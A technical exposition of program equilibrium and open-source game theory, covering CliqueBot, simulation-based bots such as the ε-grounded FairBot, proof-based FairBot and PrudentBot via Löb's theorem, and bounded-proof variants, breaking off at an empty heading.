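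Evolutionary arguments narrow the choice a little. Nakayama compares a program that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that recognises itself. Only the last is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a population of them resists any small group of newcomers playing something else. Self-recognisers can invade a population of defectors because they do as well against defectors as the defectors do, and better against each other. But evolutionary stability doesn't favour either of two versions of CliqueBot with different texts, because a population of either one resists the other.

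### Why small differences break cooperation

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave two examples of how easily the scheme fails. One player's file might contain an extra space, or one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". In both cases the texts differ, so both programs defect and the players get 1 each instead of 2. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a CliqueBot in C++ and another in Python also defect against each other.

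Howard had already noticed that anyone could create a new type of player by adding spaces to one line of his BASIC program and to the matching DATA line. Each type would cooperate only with players of the same type. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

The players must therefore agree on an exact text beforehand. They can do this by talking first, as the CloneBot group did in the 2020 tournament *The Darwin Game*. Oesterheld thought such agreement was very difficult for people who write their programs independently and at different times. Sharing a description is not enough, because two people who both implement "cooperate only with exact copies" will almost certainly write different program text.

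Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls CliqueBot a "poor citizen" because it defects against a program that is functionally identical but formatted differently. But two CliqueBots with different formatting are not quite functionally identical, as Filan noticed about the reversed if-clause. If A and B are two such CliqueBots, A cooperates when given A's text and B defects, so even a perfect test for identical behaviour would tell them apart.

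A program that actually behaved like A would fare worse. Suppose someone translates A into another language, and the translation still cooperates with A's original text and defects against everything else. When the two play each other, the translation cooperates, but A defects because the translation's text differs from its own. A gets 3 and the translation gets 0. The translation would also defect against a copy of itself. Nakayama calls such programs self-sacrificing players.

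### Normalising the text

One repair is to put both texts into a standard form before comparing them. The program could remove comments and extra spaces, rename the variables in order of appearance, and rewrite every if-clause so that the equality test comes first. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) removed the comments from 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and replaced all the names with meaningless strings, without changing the programs' logic. They did this to test whether language models could predict a program's moves from the logic alone.

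Nakayama defines a *kin-recognition player*, which cooperates with every program in a chosen family and defects against all others. The family might contain every version of a program made by adding redundant instructions. A program must be able to decide in finitely many steps whether a text belongs to the family. The recursion theorem then guarantees that a suitable family exists whose members all cooperate with each other. Any two members form an equilibrium, by the same argument as for CliqueBot. Both get 2, and a player who switches to a program outside the family gets at most 1.

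It follows from *Rice's theorem* in computability theory that no program can correctly test every other program for identical behaviour. Any family will therefore exclude some programs that behave exactly like its members, and the members will exploit those programs.

A normaliser that removes too little only prevents some cooperation, but one that removes too much can be exploited. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to an if-clause. Suppose a program sets its move to C, then uses an if-clause to check whether the normalised texts differ. If they do, two indented lines record the mismatch and change the move to D. An opponent could submit the same program with the last line moved to the left margin, so that it runs every time and the program always defects. A normaliser that deleted all the spaces would treat the two programs as identical, so the original would cooperate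 and get 0, while the altered copy would get 3.

The players also have to agree on a normaliser. The organiser can remove this need by normalising every entry, running the normalised versions and passing those texts to the opponents. Plain CliqueBot would then cooperate despite differences in spacing.

Barasz and colleagues consider another repair, a list of texts with which the program will cooperate. The program's author has to choose only programs that will cooperate in return, so a person does the reasoning before the match and the program looks up the answer. Adding a text to the list also changes the program's own text, so programs that listed the old version no longer recognise it. Two programs can still recognise each other if their authors write them together. Howard described a pair that would cooperate although neither recognised its own copy.

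### Matching part of the text

Howard also suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ in everything else. But it is hard to tell which subroutine the opponent actually uses. If the comparison checks only that the shared subroutine appears somewhere in the text, the opponent can include it and still play D, either by never running it or by ignoring its result.

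Searching a program's text for a friendly phrase is an even weaker check. Filan described a tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site, in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose text contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He thought such checks were better than nothing when programs had to be short and fast. They help only while few entrants exploit them. Oesterheld recalled a program in an earlier tournament that contained the words other programs searched for but defected anyway.

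Making the phrase longer does not help. Suppose a program cooperates with any program whose text contains a fragment F. An opponent can write a program that always defects and paste F into a comment or a subroutine that never runs. That program gets 3 against the original, while a copy of the original would get 2. Two programs that check for F are therefore not an equilibrium in any language that lets authors include text with no effect on the move. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it compares the whole text, so a matching program cannot contain an extra instruction to defect.

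Howard contrasted his self-recognising program with the *green-beard effect* in biology, in which a single gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with the label. A mutant that has the label but does not help others can exploit them. In Howard's program, as in any CliqueBot, the label is the complete program, so copying the label also copies the behaviour.

An organiser can make fragment matching safe by requiring each entry to put the code that chooses its move in a separate section. The tournament software would run only that section, without access to anything the rest of the program has stored. Two entries with identical sections would then cooperate even if the rest of their code differed.

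## Cooperating by running the opponent's program

Two CliqueBots with different spacing defect against each other because neither examines what the other does. A program can find that out by running the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and looking at the move that comes back. Written this way, the imitator needs one instruction:

```
Imitator(opponent_text):
    play the move that opponent_text plays against my_text
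```

The formatting of the opponent's program makes no difference. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld noted that the imitator would be enough if the players submitted their programs in turn. Once Row has submitted it, Column gets 2 by replying with a program that cooperates and 1 with one that defects.

Two imitators never finish, for the same reason that an imitator and an opposer don't. Each run starts a new run of the other program and waits for its move. Neither program contains an instruction that would end this chain, so a faster computer would only make it longer.

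### Cooperating at once with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the imitator by adding one line:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_text):
    with probability ε: play C
    otherwise: play the move that opponent_text plays against my_text
```

Here ε is a small number such as 0.05. Despite its name, the *ε-grounded FairBot* doesn't search for proofs as FairBot does.

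When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of playing C without starting another run. The chance that a chain is still going after k runs is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero, so every chain ends with probability 1. The last run plays C and every run above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

To find the average length, write N for the average number of runs in a chain, including the first. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length:

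N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, a chain has 20 runs on average. Each player's program starts its own chain, so a match takes about 40 runs. About 0.6% of chains exceed 100 runs.

Now suppose Column submits this program and Row submits any program that cooperates with probability q when it reads Column's text. Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so Row's average payoff is

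1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below one half, this rises with q, and Row does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.05 the payoffs are:

| Row cooperates with probability | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.475 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The repair slightly lowers Column's payoff against a program that always defects. The ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.95 against such a program, because one time in twenty it cooperates without running the opponent's program, while CliqueBot never gets less than 1.

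The formula depends on Row's program only through q. Two players can therefore write their programs independently, with different formatting and different values of ε, and both get 2. One of them can even submit the plain imitator, because the other's program ends the chain. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, which allows ε to be as high as two thirds. He also shows that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents. CliqueBot, however, defects against the ε-grounded FairBot.

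The repair also makes matches end when the players' declarations contradict each other, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction. Suppose the ε-grounded FairBot meets an opposer that runs its opponent and plays the opposite move. If they cooperate with probabilities p and q, then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the FairBot cooperates 51% of the time and the opposer 49%. Their moves come from separate chains, so they play the same move in about half of their matches. The opposer's declaration is false in those matches, and an imitator's declaration would be false in the rest.

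### Other two-player games

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot plays the same strategy inside its nested simulations. The deepest run, which cooperates without simulating the opponent, corresponds to the first round, and the outermost run, which determines the program's actual move, corresponds to the last.

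Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games. The programmer chooses an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's move. With probability ε the program plays the opening move, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated move. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the repeated-game strategy with the same opening move and rule, such as its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat falls behind only in the first round, so it isn't very exploitable, and neither is the ε-grounded FairBot.

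The method covers only strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. "Repeat my last move if you cooperated, otherwise switch" also depends on the player's own last move, and "defect for ever once you have defected" depends on the whole history. A program would need several simulations to follow either rule, and running several simulations each time can make the process endless again.

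A single simulated move is also weak evidence about an opponent who randomises. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 then returns either $4 or $2. Suppose the players want player 1 always to send and player 2 to return $4 about half the time. Player 1's program has to send the money whether the simulated player 2 returns $4 or $2, because both are part of the plan. Player 2 can therefore return $2 every time, which leaves player 1 worse off than if it had kept the $3.

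A program can safely run more simulations if its opponent runs none. In a harsher version of the game, player 2 either returns $4 or keeps all $6. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4, and player 1's program simulates it and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. If player 2 switches to a program that keeps everything with probability q, player 2's average payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which reaches $2.25 at q = 0.25. Player 2 therefore earns more by cheating a little than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never above $2.

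### Three or more players

The natural extension to three players is a program that cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents' programs. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the tenth level of simulation would contain about 600 runs on average.

The process may never end. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it cooperates at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

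h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, the probability of halting cannot exceed the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, that is about 0.053, so the program would fail to halt about 19 times in 20.

In some games one simulation is enough. Consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everybody's score and each defector keeps 2 instead. All three get 3 if they cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. A program can pick one opponent at random, run it and copy its move. If player 1 always defects, each of the others defects with probability p, where

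p = (1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2.

The first term covers simulating player 1, and the second covers simulating the remaining player, who defects with the same probability p. The solution is p = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or 0.905 when ε = 0.05. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 2p = 1.81, so defecting lowers its total payoff. The programs form an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one third.

This works because defecting punishes everyone, so a program's response doesn't have to depend on who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe another game in which it does have to. Players 2 and 3 can each gain 5 by defecting, making each of the other two players lose 3. Player 1 can punish one of them only by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and gets a defection, player 2 may have defected first, or may have been punishing player 3 for defecting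 deeper in the simulation. Player 1's program cannot determine from that one move which of them to punish.

### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues solved this by treating randomness as an input. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and makes all its random choices by reading the list. A program that runs another program can choose which list to pass on, which lets it control when the simulation stops.

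Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The program works as follows:

1. It looks for the first number below ε. This is 0.02, and three numbers come before it, so the program is on step 3.
2. It runs all the players' programs, including its own, on the list without its first three numbers. That list starts with 0.02, so these runs are on step 0 and play their opening moves.
3. It runs them all again on the list without its first two numbers, which puts them on step 1, and then on the list without its first number, which puts them on step 2.
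4. It now has a move from each player for steps 0, 1 and 2, and chooses its own move from that history.

Every simulation is on an earlier step than the run that started it, so the process must end. A program can now use the whole history, and player 1 in the last game can punish whoever defected first.

The number of runs still grows quickly, because each simulation repeats the simulations below it. With three players, a program on step 3 causes 64 runs, counting itself, but only ten are different. If the programs repeat all these runs, the average run time is infinite for small ε. Storing and reusing each result makes it finite, and with ε = 0.05 and three players, one program needs about 57 simulations on average. In a tournament, the organiser's software would have to store the results, since programs by different authors don't share memory.

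### What shared randomness makes possible

If every player's program receives the same list, they are all on the same step and simulate the same history. The program game is then equivalent to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε and in which only the last round counts. No program can determine whether its step is the last.

Cooper and colleagues used this to prove a folk theorem. It applies to any payoffs that the players can reach on average, including by coordinating their moves with a shared coin, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. For a small enough ε, some set of these programs gives the players those payoffs in equilibrium. This includes outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. For example, the two friends choosing between cafés can average 1.5 each, because their programs can use a shared random number to pick the café.

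A move that depends on private random numbers can differ between a simulation and the match, so the programs have to discourage players from using them. They run each other with a special instruction that returns a warning instead of a move whenever the program being run reads its private random numbers, and they punish players whose programs trigger the warning. Filan objected that players might not think to coordinate on such a rule, because a player's private randomness seems to be their own business. Oesterheld agreed that the objection was reasonable and suggested that programs might punish private randomness only in games where it does harm, such as one in which a thief picks one of 20 targets at random.

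The players also have to agree on the source of the random numbers and on ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game, so the theorem doesn't apply. Oesterheld called the need for agreement a drawback of the method compared with his original program, which doesn't require it.

An organiser could give all the programs the same list. Without an organiser, each player could put a random string of bits in their program, and the programs could combine the strings to generate a common list. No player could bias the result if the others chose their strings at random. But finite strings can produce only finitely many lists, so there must be a highest possible step. A program on that step cannot be in a simulation, so it can defect without being caught. Longer strings make this situation rarer and harder to exploit.

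### What is out of reach without it

If the programs have only private lists, each passes its own list to its simulations. Row's program then simulates one history and Column's simulates another, and neither history determines what the opponent does in the match.

This makes no difference in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, where each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's score whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues proved that in such games their programs can still reach any payoffs above the minimax payoffs, as long as the players can reach them by choosing their moves independently. The three-player game with punishment by transfer is of this kind. A player who defects gains 5 and loses up to 3 from each of the other two players' responses, so cooperation is stable if ε is below one sixth.

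The theorem fails in games where two players must punish at the same time. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects gets 14 and those who don't get 0, though if all three defect, the third also gets 0. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. It takes two lawyers to stop a defector, and they enforce a split of 9 each.

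With shared randomness, cooperation is an equilibrium. After a defection, the other two pirates both hire lawyers at every later step. The defector gains 4 at one step and then loses 1 at each later step. There are (1 − ε)/ε later steps on average, so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most one fifth.

With private randomness, suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations. Each of the other pirates sees the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16. Pirate 1's average payoff is then

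¾ × (9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14) + ¼ × (9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues proved that no other program based only on simulation can sustain full cooperation here. The result covers programs that use their opponents' programs only by running them, either against each other or against further programs of the same kind. It assumes that the programs halt whatever moves their opponents make. A player can submit a program that defects only when its simulations go at least a chosen number of levels deep, and the other programs detect this only when their own simulations go deeper still. Some choice of depth always makes this profitable for one of the pirates.

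Text comparison sustains full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. If pirate 1 submits a different text, both others are certain to detect it and hire lawyers. Simulation tolerates harmless differences between programs but also, in games like this one, some harmful ones.

### Keeping a simulation indistinguishable from the match

The payoff calculation for the ε-grounded FairBot assumed that Row's program cooperates with the same probability q in a simulation as in the match. If Row's program could tell a simulation from the match, it would cooperate in every simulation and defect in the match. Column's program would then always cooperate, and Row would get a payoff of 3.

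The ε-grounded FairBot runs the opponent against FairBot's own real text, which removes the most obvious sign that the run is a test. Programs that run the opponent against something else are easier to fool. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The post then gives an opponent that exploits this testing program by running whatever program it faces on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the opponent cooperates with it. The testing program crashes when it tries to run the empty input, so the opponent defects against it. The testing program still cooperates, because the opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. The post concludes that an opponent can always detect a test run against a program that ignores its input.

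A program could also detect that it is being simulated by checking a clock, the number of unfinished runs in memory or the computing time left, so the organiser has to hide these from it as part of isolating the submitted code.

### Time limits, stalling and defaults

The theory assumes that programs halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when a program doesn't halt, so their results don't cover an entrant who wastes time on purpose. A tournament needs a time limit, which gives entrants a reason to stall.

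Suppose programs have ten seconds and Column's program waits nine seconds before defecting, as one did in 2013. If Row's program runs it once, Row's program still has a second left to answer. If it runs Column's program twice, it runs out of time, while Column's program answers within the limit. The payoffs depend on how the organiser scores Row's missing move:

| Rule for a program that runs out of time | Row | Column |
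|---|---|---|
| It counts as cooperating | 0 | 3 |
| It counts as defecting | 1 | 1 |
| The 2013 rule | 0 | 1 |

Counting a timeout as cooperation rewards stalling with the highest payoff in the game. The rule in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* gives the staller nothing extra, but it lets the staller lower an opponent's payoff below 1, which matters when entrants compare total scores. Disqualification, the rule in the Manifold tournament that Filan described, is worse because a staller might remove its opponents from the contest. Counting a timeout as defection avoids all three problems. Oesterheld suggests the same default for programs that never halt.

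Entrants can also protect themselves by limiting how long their program runs a simulation. The program must then treat an unfinished simulation as a defection, since otherwise an opponent could stall in the simulation, defect in the match and get 3. However, it then also defects against honest programs that are slow.

The ε-grounded FairBot is sometimes slow, so its author has to choose ε with the limit in mind. Suppose there is time for 20 runs in a chain, and the program defects if the chain is longer:

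| ε | Chance that a chain between two copies is too long | Payoff to a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 1.40 |

A larger ε makes accidental defection rarer but lets defectors gain more. At ε = 0.2, a defector still gets much less than the 2 it could get by cooperating, so the larger value is better when the limit is tight.

A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposed counting computing steps instead of seconds. Each program starts with a budget and gives part of it to any program that it runs, which can do the same. A budget of a million steps shrinks to about one after 20 levels if every run passes on half, but it lasts for 1,000 levels if every run keeps 1,000 steps and passes on the rest.

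Filan thought it wasteful for two copies of the program to call each other repeatedly when the answer is always C. Oesterheld replied that software could recognise this pattern before running anything and return C at once.

### Cooperating with unconditional cooperators

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Filan thought this "pretty sad". He said that people do enter badly designed programs in real tournaments, and that a good entry should exploit them.

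Oesterheld doubted that cooperating with CooperateBot was always a mistake. The right response depends on who wrote the opponent and why. Nobody has a reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, but a player who understands program games might submit CooperateBot as part of a plan. Such a player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot (the strategy "wubbles" announced in 2013), the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on.

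Suppose the player picks CooperateBot with probability ε and each later program with 1 − ε times the probability of the one before. An opponent that defects against every program gets 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from each of the others, for an average of 1 + 2ε. A defector gets the same from the ε-grounded FairBot, and this is less than 2 whenever ε is below one half. An entrant who exploits CooperateBot may therefore lose more against the programs that check for such exploitation than it gains from CooperateBot.

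Oesterheld thought a CooperateBot in an actual tournament was far more likely to be a weak entry. He guessed that perhaps 30% of entries would do nothing useful, and said that an entrant who wants to win should mostly try to exploit these programs.

Doing so reliably is difficult. The program must determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game it could test this by defecting once, but in a one-shot game it makes only one move. It could check whether the opponent's program ever uses its input, and defect if it doesn't. Oesterheld regarded such checks as useful tricks rather than a principled solution. They detect only the kinds of cooperators their author anticipated, and an opponent can evade this one by reading its input and ignoring the result.

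If the tournament let programs run each other but not read each other's text, the question would have a clearer meaning. The organiser's software could return D for every call the opponent makes to the program, and report whether the opponent still cooperates. CooperateBot would, while the ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate only with probability ε.

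## Cooperating by proving what the opponent will do

A program can also find out what its opponent will do without running it, by looking for a proof. FairBot works this way:

```
FairBot(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof that opponent_text plays C against my_text:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

Vladimir Slepnev devised FairBot in an unpublished 2012 draft, and Barasz and colleagues published it. Their proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA). To keep the logic simple, they let FairBot search proofs of every length. No real program can do this, because the search would never end if there were no proof.

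FairBot cooperates only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates. Because PA is sound, FairBot never gets 0, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Its opponent can get at most 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so if FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, the two copies form a program equilibrium.

The argument fails if the proof system is unsound. If an author adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, an opponent could submit a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. This program always defects, but the faulty system proves that it cooperates, so a FairBot using that system would cooperate and get 0.

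FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because there is a short proof that CooperateBot always plays C. It defects against DefectBot, which always plays D. But when two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning appears circular.

### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □P for the statement "PA proves P". This is itself a statement about whole numbers, so PA can prove things about it. Write PA ⊢ P when PA does prove P. Löb's theorem is:

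if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove that P is true *provided that* P has a proof, then PA can prove P outright.

This is surprising because PA is sound, so □P → P is true for every P. Yet PA cannot prove every instance of it. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove that claim only if it also proved 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

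Now take two FairBots, which may have different texts. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 plays C against FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 plays C against FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

1. FairBot 1 plays C if PA proves B, and FairBot 2 plays C if PA proves A. PA can establish this from the two texts, so PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it, so PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
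3. Putting these together, PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A and B.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs play C.

### Why the argument is not circular

It can look as if the FairBots cooperate only because they cooperate. But the third step says only what would follow if a proof existed, and Löb's theorem then supplies the proof. The theorem's own proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quining program does. Call it Ψ, and let it mean "if this sentence has a proof, then P":

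Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).

The proof of P then goes like this:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give P, so PA proves P. PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so PA ⊢ □Ψ → □P.
2. The theorem assumes that PA ⊢ □P → P. Therefore PA ⊢ □Ψ → P.
3. But "□Ψ → P" is what Ψ means, so PA ⊢ Ψ.
4. PA can check the proof it has just produced, so PA ⊢ □Ψ.
5. From steps 2 and 4, PA ⊢ P.

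No step assumes P. The supposition in step 1 serves only to establish an "if … then" statement. The proof is also finite, and it doesn't have to show that FairBot 1 proves that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves something, and so on forever.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, concede that this proof may leave readers unsatisfied, because Ψ is hard to relate to anything the programs do. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof that opens with "this proof is a proof of P", and list the conjecture as an open problem.

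No similar argument makes two FairBots defect. A FairBot defects when its search for a proof that the other program cooperates fails. A proof that the other program defects does not establish, inside PA, that this search will fail, because PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent and so also proves that the other program cooperates.

The derivation depends on what the two programs do, not on how they are written. FairBots in different programming languages therefore cooperate, which CliqueBots cannot do. They can even use different proof systems, as long as both can prove everything PA proves. A FairBot with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that has the axiom "PA is consistent".

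### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and compared CooperateBot to a cold virus. A person with a cold might reason that the virus has "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but would not repay it by infecting friends.

Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot:

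```
PrudentBot(opponent_text):
    if PA proves that opponent_text plays C against my_text
    and PA+1 proves that opponent_text plays D against DefectBot:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists amounts to proving that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so if PrudentBot used PA for the DefectBot test as well, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

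PrudentBot's results against four opponents are:

| Opponent | Does PA prove that the opponent cooperates? | Does PA+1 prove that it defects against DefectBot? | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | yes | no | D, C | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | no | yes | D, D | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | yes | yes | C, C | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | C, C | 2, 2 |

In the last two rows, the "yes" in the first column of proofs comes from Löb's theorem. PA can prove that PA+1 proves what the DefectBot test requires. This leaves PrudentBot with the same condition as FairBot, so the derivation for two FairBots applies again.

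PrudentBot is close to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. But PrudentBot checks the second condition by using DefectBot in place of a defecting PrudentBot, and an opponent can tell the two apart. If a program cooperates with everybody except DefectBot, PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting.

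A programmer cannot avoid the problem by leaving DefectBot out. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it tests its opponent against some other program. Suppose a program decides only by what PA can prove about the opponent's move in the current match. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the program must treat the two opponents alike.

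No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues give a less arbitrary example, TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2.

### Calculating outcomes without searching for proofs

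LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that works out such matches without searching for a proof. It relies on Kripke semantics, a standard way of deciding what follows in the logic of provability. For programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, the method comes down to calculating their moves in stages:

- PA counts as proving a statement if the statement held at every earlier stage.
- PA+1 counts as proving a statement if it held at every earlier stage except stage 0.

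There is nothing before stage 0, so PA counts as proving everything there, as it would if it were inconsistent. After a few stages the moves stop changing, and those final moves are the outcome. The table gives the moves of the program named first:

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
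| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot using PA for both tests, against FairBot | C | D | D |

The PrudentBot in the last row needs FairBot to have defected against DefectBot at every earlier stage. FairBot cooperated with DefectBot at stage 0, so it fails this test from stage 1 onwards. The ordinary PrudentBot uses PA+1, which leaves out stage 0, so FairBot passes.

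### Searching only for short proofs

A real program can't search for a proof forever. DupocBot is a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k symbols. It plays C if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise it plays D. There are only finitely many proofs of that length, so DupocBot always halts.

Its mirror image is CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot plays D if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise plays C. Critch and colleagues use it to show how much the limit k matters. When k is ten, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than ten characters. When k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

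DupocBot is safe at any budget. If k is too small, it finds nothing and defects, so it gets at least 1.

Whether two DupocBots cooperate depends on a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement that mentions the budget, such as "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". In the form that DupocBot needs, the theorem is:

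if the proof system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then for every k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

A single proof of fixed length covers every budget k above a certain size. To apply to a particular budget, the proof must include that number, which takes few symbols. One million, for example, takes 20 digits in binary. The proof therefore hardly grows as k increases, and at some point it fits within the budget.

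DupocBot meets the theorem's condition because it would cooperate if a proof of at most k symbols showed that it cooperates with its copy. Two copies with a large enough budget therefore both play C. Critch extended the result to programs with different texts and budgets, provided that both budgets are large enough and each program accepts longer proofs about opponents with longer texts.

### Outcomes that surprised experts

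Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and academics in computer science what DupocBot would do against a copy of itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and DupocBot would defect. Most of them expected an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

Two CupodBots with a large budget both defect. This is just as unexpected, because CupodBot seems the kinder program, since it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never defects against a cooperator. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Each gets 1, while two DupocBots get 2 each.

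Two other programs look for proofs of conditional statements. One is CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which plays C if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large budgets, it cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot, and like DupocBot it never gets a payoff of 0.

DIMCID plays D if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise plays C. In logic, this statement is true whenever DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore prove this statement too, and DIMCID would defect. By the bounded theorem, it defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. Critch and colleagues had set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and given the answer as (C, C), which Duclaux and colleagues showed is wrong. Van der Hoek and colleagues had made a similar mistake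 about the rule "given that I cooperate, he cooperates as well".

### DupocBot against CupodBot

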